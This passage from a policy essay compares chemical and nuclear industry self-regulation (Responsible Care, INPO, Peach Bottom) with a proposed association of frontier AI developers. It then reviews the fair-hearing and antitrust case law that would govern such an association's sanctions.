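Membership could still have reduced accidents without reducing pollution. According to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, preventing accidents lowers a company's insurance and liability costs, and often takes management attention more than money. Workers also want a safe plant for their own sake. Cutting emissions may require a company to redesign production, and for many chemicals the law did not require any cut. The gain from breaking the rule (g in the first section) was therefore small or even negative for safety, but large for pollution. Reminders from other chief executives may be enough to improve safety, but reducing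 pollution needs a penalty.

When a developer is racing a competitor, skipping a safety test probably resembles the pollution case. The developer gains several weeks, and if the model proves harmless, the public may never learn that it skipped the test. Security against hackers is closer to the accident case, since a developer whose model weights are stolen is harmed immediately. An association without penalties might therefore improve security somewhat but do very little for testing.

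King and Lenox compare chemical companies with fishermen to explain another weakness of shared reputation as a motive. Fishermen who overfish have fewer fish to catch, so they have to deal with the overfishing itself. Chemical companies were protecting their public reputation, which their association could also improve through public relations.

### Distributors who lost their membership

The National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members buy chemicals from manufacturers and resell them, did expel members under its own code, which it started in 1991. According to Nash, it suspended several companies that missed the first self-assessment deadline in 1992, and all of them later complied and rejoined. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer. After it made on-site inspections compulsory in 1998, it expelled nine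 more for refusing them.

The distributors' association could be stricter than the manufacturers' because its members wanted the inspections. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check how their distributors handled chemicals, so a distributor with many suppliers faced a different audit from each. A single inspection by an outside firm was less trouble and helped reassure the manufacturers the distributor depended on. This made membership valuable in a way that the manufacturers' association could not easily match. Nash concludes that environmental codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on the firms they trade with.

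The distributors' association expelled companies for refusing an inspection, which is much easier to prove than bad performance. Companies that accepted an inspection and did badly had a year to correct the problems and pay for another visit. By April 2000, three of more than 120 inspected companies were in that position. The association also kept the names of expelled companies secret, so customers could not easily avoid them. Nash knew of no study testing whether the distributors' stricter code improved their environmental record, so their example shows that a trade association can expel members, but not how much good expulsion does.

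Two other associations that Nash covers required less of their members. Forest and paper companies had to adopt their association's code, but an outside audit was optional, and about 36 percent had chosen or completed one. Textile manufacturers did not have to adopt theirs, and only about a third took part. Many of the participants sold to clothing brands such as Levi's and The Gap, which had codes of their own.

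Large buyers could do something similar in AI. A bank or government department that buys a model could insist on a recent outside inspection, and the association could provide one that all of these buyers accepted. A developer that refused it would lose sales as well as its membership. But this would work only if the buyers cared about the inspection. Chemical manufacturers cared about their distributors partly because their own association's code required them to.

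### Inspectors from outside

The American Chemistry Council eventually accepted much of the criticism. From 1998 each member had to set at least one performance goal and report publicly on its progress. In June 2002 the association approved compulsory certification by independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and every member had to complete a first round by the end of 2007. Certificates lasted three years.

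King suggests that his research with Lenox helped bring this about. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report that credited their work with directly helping the program achieve its promise. The trade magazine Chemical Processing called the program's evolution, with its compulsory compliance and auditing, "remarkable".

Two studies of chemical plants found no clear benefit from third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (*Economic Inquiry*, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on members' emissions. Li and colleagues had earlier cited a 2013 draft on the same subject as evidence that members reduced pollution more after certification, but the published results do not support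 that. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

Certification may still have had a modest benefit, since noisy data can hide a small effect and serious accidents are rare. One likely reason for the disappointing results is that the auditors certified management practices, and a plant can have excellent procedures for tracking its emissions and still emit a great deal. An AI association that certified its members' safety frameworks could make the same mistake, because a certificate would show that a company had a process for testing models but not what it did when a test went badly.

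Membership did benefit companies by reducing routine government scrutiny. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members of Responsible Care had fewer planned inspections by the federal workplace safety agency than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones, although they were no less likely to be inspected overall. Such relief raises V, so it gives an association something to take away. It also removes some of the independent checks that might catch a member breaking the rules. A government that offered AI developers similar relief should make the relief depend on results it can verify, and withdraw it from any company the association disciplines.

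### What outsiders could measure

Responsible Care was weak at detecting noncompliance, and members had never seen the association use its sanction. Adding certification made missing procedures easier to detect, but apparently not enough to change the plants' emissions. King and Lenox conclude that a self-regulating industry may need "informed outsiders" to impose penalties, and they contrast chemicals with nuclear power, where a federal regulator backed the operators' association.

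Researchers could reach these conclusions because the law required members and non-members to report the same chemicals to the EPA. The companies measured their own emissions, so the data were imperfect, but the association could not control which figures its members released. King and Lenox note that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible".

Frontier AI is such an industry for now. Outsiders have no comparable set of figures showing, for every developer, how many planned tests it skipped or how long outside testers had with each model before release. The researchers who scored AI companies on their White House commitments had to rely on what the companies chose to disclose. Anybody can test a released model for dangerous abilities, much as a neighbor can test the river below a factory. But outsiders can't tell from those tests whether the developer ran its own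 before release, and they can't test models that a company uses only internally.

Even with good data, a handful of developers would be too few for the statistical methods that King and Lenox used on 1,500 firms. Outsiders would have to examine individual cases and how each company's conduct changed. The planned Standards Authority could make this possible by having its founders publish the same few figures, such as the days of outside testing each model received and the number of serious findings still open at release. Publication should start before the Authority's rules take effect. King and Lenox could tell that chemical companies did not improve faster after joining Responsible Care only because they had three years of figures from before the programme began.

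## The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The companies that run American nuclear power plants have inspected one another since 1980 through a private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They pay for it, lend it staff and let it grade their plants. Like Responsible Care, INPO was founded in response to a disaster that damaged a whole industry's reputation, but there is a much stronger case that it changed how its members behave. It is probably the best example of firms disciplining each other over the risk of a catastrophe. However, a federal agency that could close plants backed INPO, so it is harder to tell how much of this discipline was private.

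### Why the utilities founded it

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, partly melted down after a relief valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Nuclear utilities founded INPO that December on the recommendation of a panel President Carter had set up, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

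The Three Mile Island accident hurt every company that owned a reactor. The public turned against nuclear power, and regulators tightened the rules for well-run plants as well as bad ones. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), a history of INPO based on more than a hundred interviews, takes its title from this predicament.

A shared reputation can also lead companies to hide problems. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, but abruptly settled under pressure from other nuclear utilities after the case began to reveal damaging information about both companies.

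Trout also points out that the utilities had a financial stake in each other's safety before the accident. Under a 1975 change to the Price-Anderson Act, the law on nuclear liability, all of them had to contribute if an accident anywhere exhausted the owner's insurance. But they would owe the money only after a disaster, and they did not create an inspectorate until an accident had cost them something.

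### How INPO inspects and grades

INPO's inspection teams combine its own staff with engineers and managers on loan from other plants. The borrowed inspectors know how a plant should run and are hard to fool, and they take good ideas back to their own plants. Each team watches the operators work, compares what it sees with earlier findings, and presents the results to the company's senior executives. Around 2011, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

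INPO then gives the plant a numerical grade, with 1 the best. It does not publish the grades, but its president has shown chief executives at an annual meeting how each company's plants scored. Unlike the chemical association's ranking, these scores don't come from the companies. Ellis, a former INPO president, lists numerical grades, tough language, pressure from the rest of the industry and insurance rates among the ways INPO holds members accountable.

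A plant with a poor grade gets its next inspection early, with shorter visits in between. If that does not help, INPO's president writes to the company's chief executive, meets him privately and finally goes to the board. INPO took all of these steps at one plant in the 1980s.

### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran the two-reactor Peach Bottom plant in southern Pennsylvania. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and it ordered the plant to shut down. About a year later, the company's two top executives had left.

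Trout, citing Rees, writes that INPO orchestrated their firing by leaking damaging information to the NRC. Documents from the time support a less dramatic account. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out its dealings with the company in a letter to a committee of the company's board, and Austin (1988), then the president of Philadelphia Electric, forwarded the letter to the NRC. The agency gave its own chronology in the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). Together they give this order of events:

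| Date | INPO | NRC and the company |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 – January 1985 | Finds declining performance and tells the two top executives | |
| June 1985 | | An NRC inspector sees an operator apparently asleep |
| December 1985 – January 1986 | Gives the plant its lowest grade, 5 | |
| June 1986 | | NRC criticizes management and fines the company |
| October – November 1986 | Raises the grade to 4 | NRC's chairman meets the chief executive privately |
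| 31 March 1987 | | NRC orders the shutdown |
| August – October 1987 | Tells board members that little has changed; grades the plant 5 again | NRC rebukes the executives and finds their recovery plan inadequate |
| 11 January 1988 | Sends its letter to the board committee | |
| February – April 1988 | | The two executives leave |
| August 1988 | | NRC fines the company and its operators |

INPO warned the company more than two years before the shutdown, when it told the chief executive, James Everett, that managers were unwilling to confront poor performance. A year later, Pate wrote to him that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low". Everett and his colleagues became defensive. The NRC had no more success. It fined the company $200,000 in June 1986, after three earlier fines that also involved staff errors.

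But engineers from General Electric, not INPO's inspectors, exposed the sleeping. The company had hired the engineers to make the operators more professional. They complained to the company's managers without result, so they went to the NRC. INPO's inspectors had told the company in November 1986, less than five months before the shutdown, that the plant had slightly improved. An inspection by experienced peers can show that supervision is weak, but operators are likely to stay awake while the inspectors are there.

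INPO also struggled to get evidence after the shutdown. In December 1987 it asked to see the company's internal investigation, but the company refused. Pate called Austin and insisted that a safety organization had a right to the facts. Austin then let one INPO manager read the file at headquarters. In the file, a seven-inch stack of interview notes, witnesses described rubber-band fights, video games and a time when everybody in the control room was asleep. FINRA could have barred someone who withheld such a file, but INPO had to persuade the company to share it.

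In a letter of 11 January 1988, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but he directed most of his criticism at headquarters. The company had removed or punished operators, shift supervisors and the plant manager, but apparently nobody above them. Pate wrote that giving the same executives new titles would not change the way the company worked. He wanted the company to bring in several senior people from outside and hold those responsible to account.

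He asked the company to give copies of the letter to the NRC, its insurer and the other utilities that owned shares of the plant, but he did not leak it. The company sent the NRC a copy on 29 January, with a note in which Austin said the letter raised "no new substantive issues".

Austin resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. On 16 February a New Jersey utility that owned part of Peach Bottom lent the company one of its executives, Corbin McNeill, to run the company's nuclear operations. On 7 March the company named a new president and said that Everett would retire after the annual meeting in April, according to the NRC's *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence* (1988).

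### Who deserves the credit

The timing suggests that INPO's letter to the board had an effect. Everett and Austin had kept their jobs for nine months after the shutdown, even after a public rebuke from the NRC's chairman. An NRC spokesman called it the strongest he had heard the chairman give, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). Austin left about three weeks after INPO sent its letter. The company also said it had included two of INPO's three recommendations in its next restart plan, including the one on accountability.

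The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, disagreed, telling a Senate subcommittee that INPO's conclusions resembled concerns the NRC had already raised about the company's plans (Zech, 1988). Zech had an interest in saying so, but the record largely supports him, since the NRC had criticized the company's management in June 1986 and again in the autumn of 1987. The fairest division of the credit is probably the one in the NRC's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (1988), which concluded that the company responded fully only after considerable prodding from the NRC and other outside organizations.

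INPO's warnings had little effect while the plant was still earning money. The shutdown cost the company $58 million in 1987, and only the NRC could end it, so by January 1988 the directors badly needed to satisfy their critics. The NRC's fine that August was $1.25 million, then a record but only about 2 percent of the shutdown's 1987 cost. However, shareholders and customers bore most of the cost of the shutdown, and the executives responsible could wait for it to end. INPO told the directors which people were the problem. The NRC had long been reluctant to do that, because it believed it should regulate power plants and leave their owners to manage people.

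INPO was just as blunt in 1997 with Commonwealth Edison, the country's biggest nuclear operator. It told the company that its nuclear program "has never run well" and never would without a major change in its management culture. Nuclear Engineering International reported that two of the company's plants, Zion and LaSalle, were already shut by the time the report became public. As at Peach Bottom, INPO had more leverage because the plants were not running.

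### What leaving would cost

Membership in INPO is voluntary, yet every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. A utility that left would have trouble insuring its reactors. Most nuclear utilities buy property insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company owned by its policyholders. Trout reports that NEIL sells policies only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry insurance for cleaning up after an accident, so a utility that lost its NEIL policy might struggle to keep its license. In the notation of the first section, V is very large, and much of it comes from the government.

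Insurance also solves part of the problem of getting rivals to punish one another. The insurer can raise a plant's premium when its grade falls, without a vote by the members. And since the policyholders own the insurer, each loses a little when another has an accident.

Insurance still failed to get Philadelphia Electric to act in time. NEIL had required the company to share INPO's evaluations since November 1984, so the insurer should have known about the grade of 5 more than a year before the shutdown. Pate's letter mentions no action by NEIL. Either NEIL did little, or the executives preferred a higher premium to admitting that they had a problem.

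The third support is the NRC. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling, concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but cannot replace it. Trout cites researchers who argue that the threat of tougher regulation keeps the nuclear system working. DeMarzo and colleagues' model predicts the same.

Both the universal membership and the government backing are now under strain. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Of the others, Oklo hoped to join soon, and Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit. Their hesitation is not necessarily reckless, since most of the nine have never built a reactor and INPO designed its methods around large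 conventional ones. But an accident at a startup would hurt the older companies just as Three Mile Island did.

The NRC plans to reduce its own inspections, and its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. He calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That may be true, but the Peach Bottom case suggests that INPO's criticism has the most effect when the NRC is ready to act on the same problem.

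### Did the plants get safer?

American reactors became more reliable. Federal energy statistics show that they produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT study that modeled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. The United States has had no accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since INPO began work.

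INPO can't be given all the credit for the improvement, which has several other possible causes. The NRC tightened its rules and put inspectors at every site. Operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. In the late 1990s many states let power companies compete, so an owner could make more money by keeping a reactor running, and specialist companies bought plants from utilities that ran them badly. Output rose about twice as much in the 1990s as in the 1980s. That timing fits these later changes at least as well as it fits INPO, though INPO's methods may also have taken time to work.

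The question is harder to settle for INPO than it was for Responsible Care because every American nuclear utility joined, leaving no nonmembers for comparison.

The lack of meltdowns is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. About 100 reactors running for 40 years make 4,000 reactor-years. If each reactor had a 1 in 4,000 chance of a serious accident every year, the country would still have had about a 37 percent chance of having none in that time. A near miss can therefore provide more information about safety than years without an accident.

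Much of what INPO asks for also saves companies money, because an accident-prone plant keeps shutting down. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. As with accident prevention in the chemical industry, a company often gains little or nothing over time by breaking the rules. This worked in INPO's favor but had little to do with its own methods.

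### The hole at Davis-Besse

The near miss came at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a stuck valve had foreshadowed the Three Mile Island accident. In March 2002, workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a layer about a quarter of an inch thick held in the cooling water. If that layer had burst, the accident could have been worse than Three Mile Island, according to Lochbaum (2017), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry. He writes that managers had repeatedly put off cleaning and inspecting the lid because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor.

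INPO had been inspecting American plants for two decades by then and was supposed to specialize in spotting this kind of management. The NRC did no better. It had wanted plants like Davis-Besse to check for cracks by the end of 2001, but it let this one run until February 2002. Its inspector general later concluded that it did so largely to spare the owner expense. The same commercial pressure can sway both peer review and government regulation, even though each is supposed to catch the other's mistakes.

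The main objection to INPO's method is that it keeps its grades secret. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it missed the danger at Davis-Besse or warned the owner without effect. People who live near a reactor have more at stake than the chief executives who see the grades, but they can't find out whether their plant has the lowest one. Residents saw Pate's letter about Peach Bottom only because the company had to deal with the NRC. The NRC then cited INPO's report as one reason not to hold formal public hearings on the origins of the plant's problems.

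INPO's defenders reply that people speak freely only in private. An operator who expects his words to appear in a newspaper or in court will say less to an inspector. A company's lawyers would fight over every sentence of a public report, and other utilities might lend fewer engineers to write it. Pate's letter gives this view some support, since few public documents about a large company are as direct.

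Keeping grades secret is easier to defend when the secrecy has limits. Philadelphia Electric could hide its grades from the public, but not from the insurer or other utilities. When it failed to improve, INPO asked for its report to go to the directors, the co-owners and the regulator. INPO relied on the company to pass its letter on, and a more stubborn one might have refused. An AI association could instead ask members to agree, when they join, that a bad report would go to their directors after 30 days and to the government after 90 if they had not fixed the problem.

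### Could AI developers build one?

Frontier AI has some of the conditions that produced INPO. A few companies with rare expertise run a technology that the public distrusts, and an accident at one could bring restrictions on all of them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel among the industries it examines.

But utilities did not compete for customers when they founded INPO. Each had its own territory, and state regulators set its prices, usually high enough to cover reasonable spending on safety. If Philadelphia Electric had a bad year, a utility in Georgia gained nothing. Suppose an accident at one AI company cost each of its rivals $2 billion in new restrictions but also brought each of them customers worth $3 billion. Each rival would be $1 billion better off, so fear of a shared fate would give them little reason to prevent the accident.

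Utilities also had fewer secrets to protect. An engineer from one plant could inspect another without learning anything that would take away its business, but an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic might learn how to build a better model. The Oil & Gas Journal raised this problem when the presidential commission suggested an INPO for oil, and added that oil companies worry more about antitrust than regulated utilities do. An AI association would find independent inspectors as hard to recruit as impartial judges, and it would need them on site more often than every two years. The outside assessors now embedded at some AI companies may be there that often.

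INPO survived after the electricity market opened to competition, which suggests that local monopolies may have mattered more for starting it than for keeping it going, much as Bernstein argued about close social ties among diamond dealers. Electricity is an easy case, though, because a reactor can usually sell all the power it makes, whatever nearby plants do.

AI developers also lack a licensing regulator and a common insurer, and Trout's proposal mainly addresses the lack of an insurer. Governments would require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, and would design the requirement to encourage them to form a mutual like NEIL. The mutual would inspect its members, charge careless ones more and give the companies a vote on its board. The government would shield their cooperation on safety from antitrust law. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum has "a very long way to go"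 before it resembles INPO.

The plan depends on insurance being mandatory. Trout expects overconfident founders to buy too little if they have the choice, and the richest developers could do without it. The insurance AI companies can buy today covers only small and medium-sized accidents.

Insurance has a mixed record in nuclear power, though it could be worthwhile without preventing every accident. A pool of ordinary insurers provided Three Mile Island's liability insurance and also monitored plants, but the accident still happened. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals may police their members better, which is plausible, but the evidence comes largely from one industry.

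A mutual of AI companies would also have very few members. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion. Split equally, a loss of that size would cost $200 million each for 100 reactors, but $4 billion each for five AI developers. Members with that much at stake would watch each other closely. They would also have a strong reason to refuse to insure a risky rival, and under Trout's mandate a company without insurance could not operate. A government would need to let a rejected company appeal to someone outside the industry before giving five competitors that power.

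## What the law allows: fair hearings and antitrust

A frontier developer can sue if an association of its competitors fines or expels it. It would probably argue that the association treated it unfairly, by hiding the charge, refusing to hear its answer or choosing judges biased against it. It would probably also argue that antitrust law forbids competitors to act together against a rival. American courts have accepted both arguments against some private bodies and rejected them for others, depending in large part on how much the punished party needed what the body controlled.

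### When a court will review an expulsion

Judges traditionally left a private association alone unless it broke its own rules, acted in bad faith or took a member's property. Courts in many states still start from that position, which would benefit a new AI association.

Courts make an exception for bodies that people can't easily do without. In *Falcone v. Middlesex County Medical Society* (1961), a New Jersey doctor held a full state license, but the county society refused him full membership because he had trained mostly at a college of osteopathy. Local hospitals allowed only society members on their staffs, so he could not treat patients in them. The New Jersey Supreme Court ordered the society to admit him. It reasoned that a body with so much control over doctors' work must use its power reasonably and for the public's benefit, and could not exclude a man the state had found qualified.

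The California Supreme Court went further in *Pinsker v. Pacific Coast Society of Orthodontists*. Pinsker could practice without joining the society, but the court held in 1969 that membership was a practical necessity for an orthodontist who wanted full professional standing. The society had rejected him because he worked with a dentist who lacked the training it required. In 1974 the court accepted that the society could have such a rule, but held that it should have told Pinsker the charge and let him answer. A society could choose its own procedure, which did not have to be a trial, and a written reply might be enough.

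In *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life* (2000), the same court ruled 4–3 that an insurer with enough market power must give a doctor a fair hearing before dropping him from its list of approved physicians. The insurer's contract let it drop him without giving a reason, but the court refused to let that clause override his right to fair procedure. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all based in California, so they could not safely rely on a clause letting their association expel members at will.

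When the Standards Authority first opened, no developer would need its approval, and a court would probably only hold the members to their contract. That would change if banks, insurers and government departments began to demand its certificate. Anything that raises V, the value of membership, strengthens the association's threat but also makes a court more likely to review how it uses that threat. The association should accept the greater chance of review, because a fair hearing takes a few weeks and reduces q, the chance that it punishes a member that kept the rules.

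### A panel made up of rivals

A disciplinary hearing offers little protection if the people deciding the case profit from a guilty finding. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), Alabama's optometry board, whose members all ran independent practices, brought charges against optometrists who worked for a chain of shops. Corporations employed nearly half of the state's optometrists, so the board members stood to win many customers if they revoked the licenses of corporate employees. The US Supreme Court agreed with the trial court that this financial interest disqualified the board members.

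*Gibson* applied the Constitution to a state agency, and the Constitution does not bind private associations in the same way. But state courts that require fair procedure also expect reasonably impartial judges, and a panel of AI developers would look less impartial than Alabama's board. If panelists from three developers voted to delay a fourth developer's model, and the delay shifted $150 million of sales to the three in equal shares, each panelist's employer would gain $50 million in sales.

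The panel might also be too lenient, since the panelists could be the next to face charges. Courts can correct a wrongful conviction if the convicted member sues, but they can't do much about leniency because nobody sues when the panel acquits a guilty member. The association would need another check on leniency, such as an outside official who can appeal acquittals.

Arbitration would solve several of these problems. Members could agree when they join that arbitrators from outside the industry will decide contested cases, with each side striking names from a list. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court can turn the arbitrators' award into an enforceable judgment. The court can throw out the award only on narrow grounds, such as corruption, evident partiality, or a refusal to hear important evidence. If the contract covers breaches committed during membership, a company could not escape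 a fine by resigning after it is charged. That would lift the limit on sanctions described in the first section, at least for fines.

Medicine and finance already use the rest of the procedure: a written charge that names the rule, time to reply, investigators who do not also judge, a decision with reasons, and an appeal. AI adds a confidentiality problem, because the accused must see the evidence against it but its competitors should not see how its model works. The panel may therefore have to read some documents that the other members never receive. If a model seems immediately dangerous, the association could suspend its certificate first and hold the hearing within days, as a hospital can with a surgeon.

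### From dress designs to electrical pipe

An association can discipline a member through a fair procedure and still violate antitrust law, which protects customers and competition as well as the accused. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. An association would much rather be judged under the rule of reason, because it could then argue that its discipline has benefits.

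The Supreme Court dealt most harshly with a private disciplinary system in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). The Guild's 176 dress manufacturers wanted to stop other firms from copying their designs and selling the copies cheaply, so they agreed not to sell to any shop that stocked copies. About 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate. The Guild sent shoppers to inspect stores, ran tribunals to decide which dresses were copies, audited its own members and fined those that sold to a blacklisted shop. Its members made more than 60 percent of dresses with a wholesale price of $10.75 or more, so a blacklisted shop had few other good suppliers.

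The Guild was excellent at industry self-discipline, with precise rules, active inspectors, judges and penalties that hurt. The Court struck the whole system down, calling the Guild "in reality an extra-governmental agency". It held that competitors could not band together to drive copying out of the market themselves, even if copying was wrong.

*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) was more favorable to self-regulators in principle. Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas that did not belong to the exchange but depended on private telephone lines to its members. In 1959 the exchange ordered its members to cut the lines. It gave Silver no warning and would not tell him why, though he asked more than once. The Court said that such a group boycott would normally be illegal per se. Congress had given the exchange a duty to regulate its members, which could have justified the order.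 The exchange might well have won if it had heard Silver's side, but it lost because it acted without notice, reasons or a hearing.

After *Silver*, expelled members could argue that any expulsion without a hearing broke antitrust law. The Court rejected that argument in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About a hundred office-supply shops owned a buying cooperative, which expelled one of them without a hearing. The cooperative said the shop had failed to report a change of ownership, while the shop suspected that the others resented its separate wholesale business. The shop could still buy from the cooperative at the normal price, but it lost its share of the profits. The Court held that the rule of reason applied unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed, even if there had been no hearing. *Silver*'s reasoning about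 procedure did not apply because Congress had not asked office-supply shops to regulate one another.

The remaining two cases involve safety standards, and in both a competitor used someone else's reputation. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), Hydrolevel was taking business from the leading maker of a device that shuts off a boiler when its water runs low. An executive of the leading company sat on the engineering society's boiler committee. He and the committee's chairman helped draft a letter asking whether a device like Hydrolevel's met the society's safety code. The society passed the letter to the chairman, who replied with a suggestion that the device was unsafe. The leading company's sales staff then showed the reply to customers. The Court held the society liable because the two men had acted with its apparent authority, even though it had gained nothing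 and its leaders had not known of the scheme.

In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of plastic pipe for electrical wires wanted a fire-safety association to permit its product in an electrical code that many states and cities adopted as law. An expert panel approved the proposal. Steel-pipe companies then recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal lost 394 to 390. The steel companies had broken none of the association's rules, but the Supreme Court refused to treat the vote as a protected attempt to influence government. It let stand a jury award of $3.8 million, tripled under antitrust law.

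### Five sanctions

Nobody can predict an antitrust verdict exactly, but three questions that run through these cases give a fair idea of the risk:

- Does the association control something its competitors need? If not, a punished company will struggle to show that competition suffered.
- Is the rule tied to safety, or does it mainly limit what customers can buy?
- Did the association apply the rule evenly and by a fair procedure? After *Northwest Wholesale* a bad hearing is not automatically illegal, but it is good evidence that safety was a pretext.

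Publishing a finding carries the least antitrust risk. If an association reports that a company released a model with half its tests unfinished, customers can decide for themselves whether to use it. The company could sue for defamation if the report were false, so the association should publish only what it can prove. It should also avoid adding a joint appeal to stop buying the model, because that would move it toward a boycott. *Hydrolevel* also suggests that no competitor of the accused company should draft the text.

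Withdrawing a certificate is nearly as safe if the standard is sound. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, cites *Eliason*, in which a court upheld a sanitation foundation's standards for commercial refrigerators. To win, a manufacturer that was refused certification had to show that the foundation had discriminated against it or that the scheme was clearly anticompetitive and unreasonable. Few AI companies could show either if outsiders ran the tests and every AI model faced the same ones. The legal risk grows with the certificate's importance, and Hovenkamp notes that a standards body covering a whole industry usually has market power.

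A member's advance agreement to a fine helps the association under contract law, although courts may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment instead of a reasonable estimate of the harm. An association can reduce this risk by tying the fine to something measurable, such as the cost of the skipped tests and the investigation. But consent is no defense to an antitrust claim. The dress manufacturers had also agreed to the Guild's fines, but the antitrust case depended on the rule those fines enforced.

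Whether an expulsion is legal under antitrust law depends on what the member loses. A company expelled from today's Frontier Model Forum would lose meetings and information, so *Northwest Wholesale* would probably protect the Forum even if its procedure were poor. An association could not count on that protection if its members shared an essential testing facility or if its certificate gave them access to most large customers. It could lower the risk by letting former members and outsiders buy the tests at a fair price, much as the expelled stationer in that case could still buy stationery.

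A joint refusal to supply computing power would hurt a developer most and be the hardest to defend. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a maker of gas heaters alleged that utilities refused to supply gas for any heater that lacked an industry association's seal of approval, and that its competitors influenced the tests. The Supreme Court held that this, if true, was illegal per se. A model needs computing power in roughly the way a heater needs gas. Courts have since become more tolerant, and Hovenkamp writes that they now judge genuine standard-setting under the rule of reason. But in *Northwest Wholesale* the Court kept the per se rule for competitors who cut a rival off from a supply it needs, and some companies that sell computing power also build frontier models.

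A cloud company may generally choose its own customers, so it could decide alone not to train models for anyone who has lost a safety certificate, and announce this in its terms of service. If every large cloud company did the same after discussing it at an association meeting, a court would probably infer an agreement. Refusing service, the strongest sanction, is therefore legal only when the companies do not coordinate it, and then the association can't promise that any of them will do it.

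### Skipped tests and slowdowns

The same penalty can be lawful for one breach and unlawful for another. Four developers might adopt two rules, each enforced with a $50 million fine. One requires an outside team to test each new model for dangerous abilities before release. The other bars members from releasing a more capable model before next June.

Developers still compete under the testing rule. A company can build a better model, test it sooner or hire more testers, and its customers learn something useful about what they are buying. Under the June rule, the companies have agreed not to offer a better product, which is close to what a cartel does when it cuts output. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause may be the most useful safety measure available but is also one of the hardest to defend, because courts could easily treat it as a restriction of output.

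Developers would have trouble defending the pause under American antitrust law by arguing that it prevents a catastrophe. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already chosen competition. A testing rule can avoid this problem because its benefits also count as benefits to competition. Buyers can't easily see whether a model is safe, and a trustworthy test lets safer companies win customers. This argument is weaker for dangers to people who never bought the model, which are the dangers that worry safety researchers most.

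Some rules fall between safety testing and an agreed slowdown. A mandatory 90-day test is a testing rule if testers need that long, but it becomes a slowdown if they need only 20 days. A safety threshold that no existing model can meet amounts to a pause. An association could protect itself by recording the technical reason for each requirement before anyone knows which member it will delay, and by allowing a model's release as soon as it passes.

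Hovenkamp makes much the same distinction. He thinks a private agreement that simply restrains innovation is unlikely to work, because competitors who set their own pace will choose the profitable one, though he allows that a sufficiently powerful threat might change the courts' attitude. He is far more hopeful about a properly designed standards body, whose members may agree not to deploy a product that the body has identified as unsafe. On that view, a private body may discipline a developer for releasing a model that failed its test, but not merely for moving too fast.

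### The waiver that nobody granted

Dario Amodei raised the legal problem in his 12 September essay, writing that the US government could help by mediating between the companies, or at least by issuing a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an antitrust exemption, and the next day OpenAI confirmed its work with Anthropic and Google.

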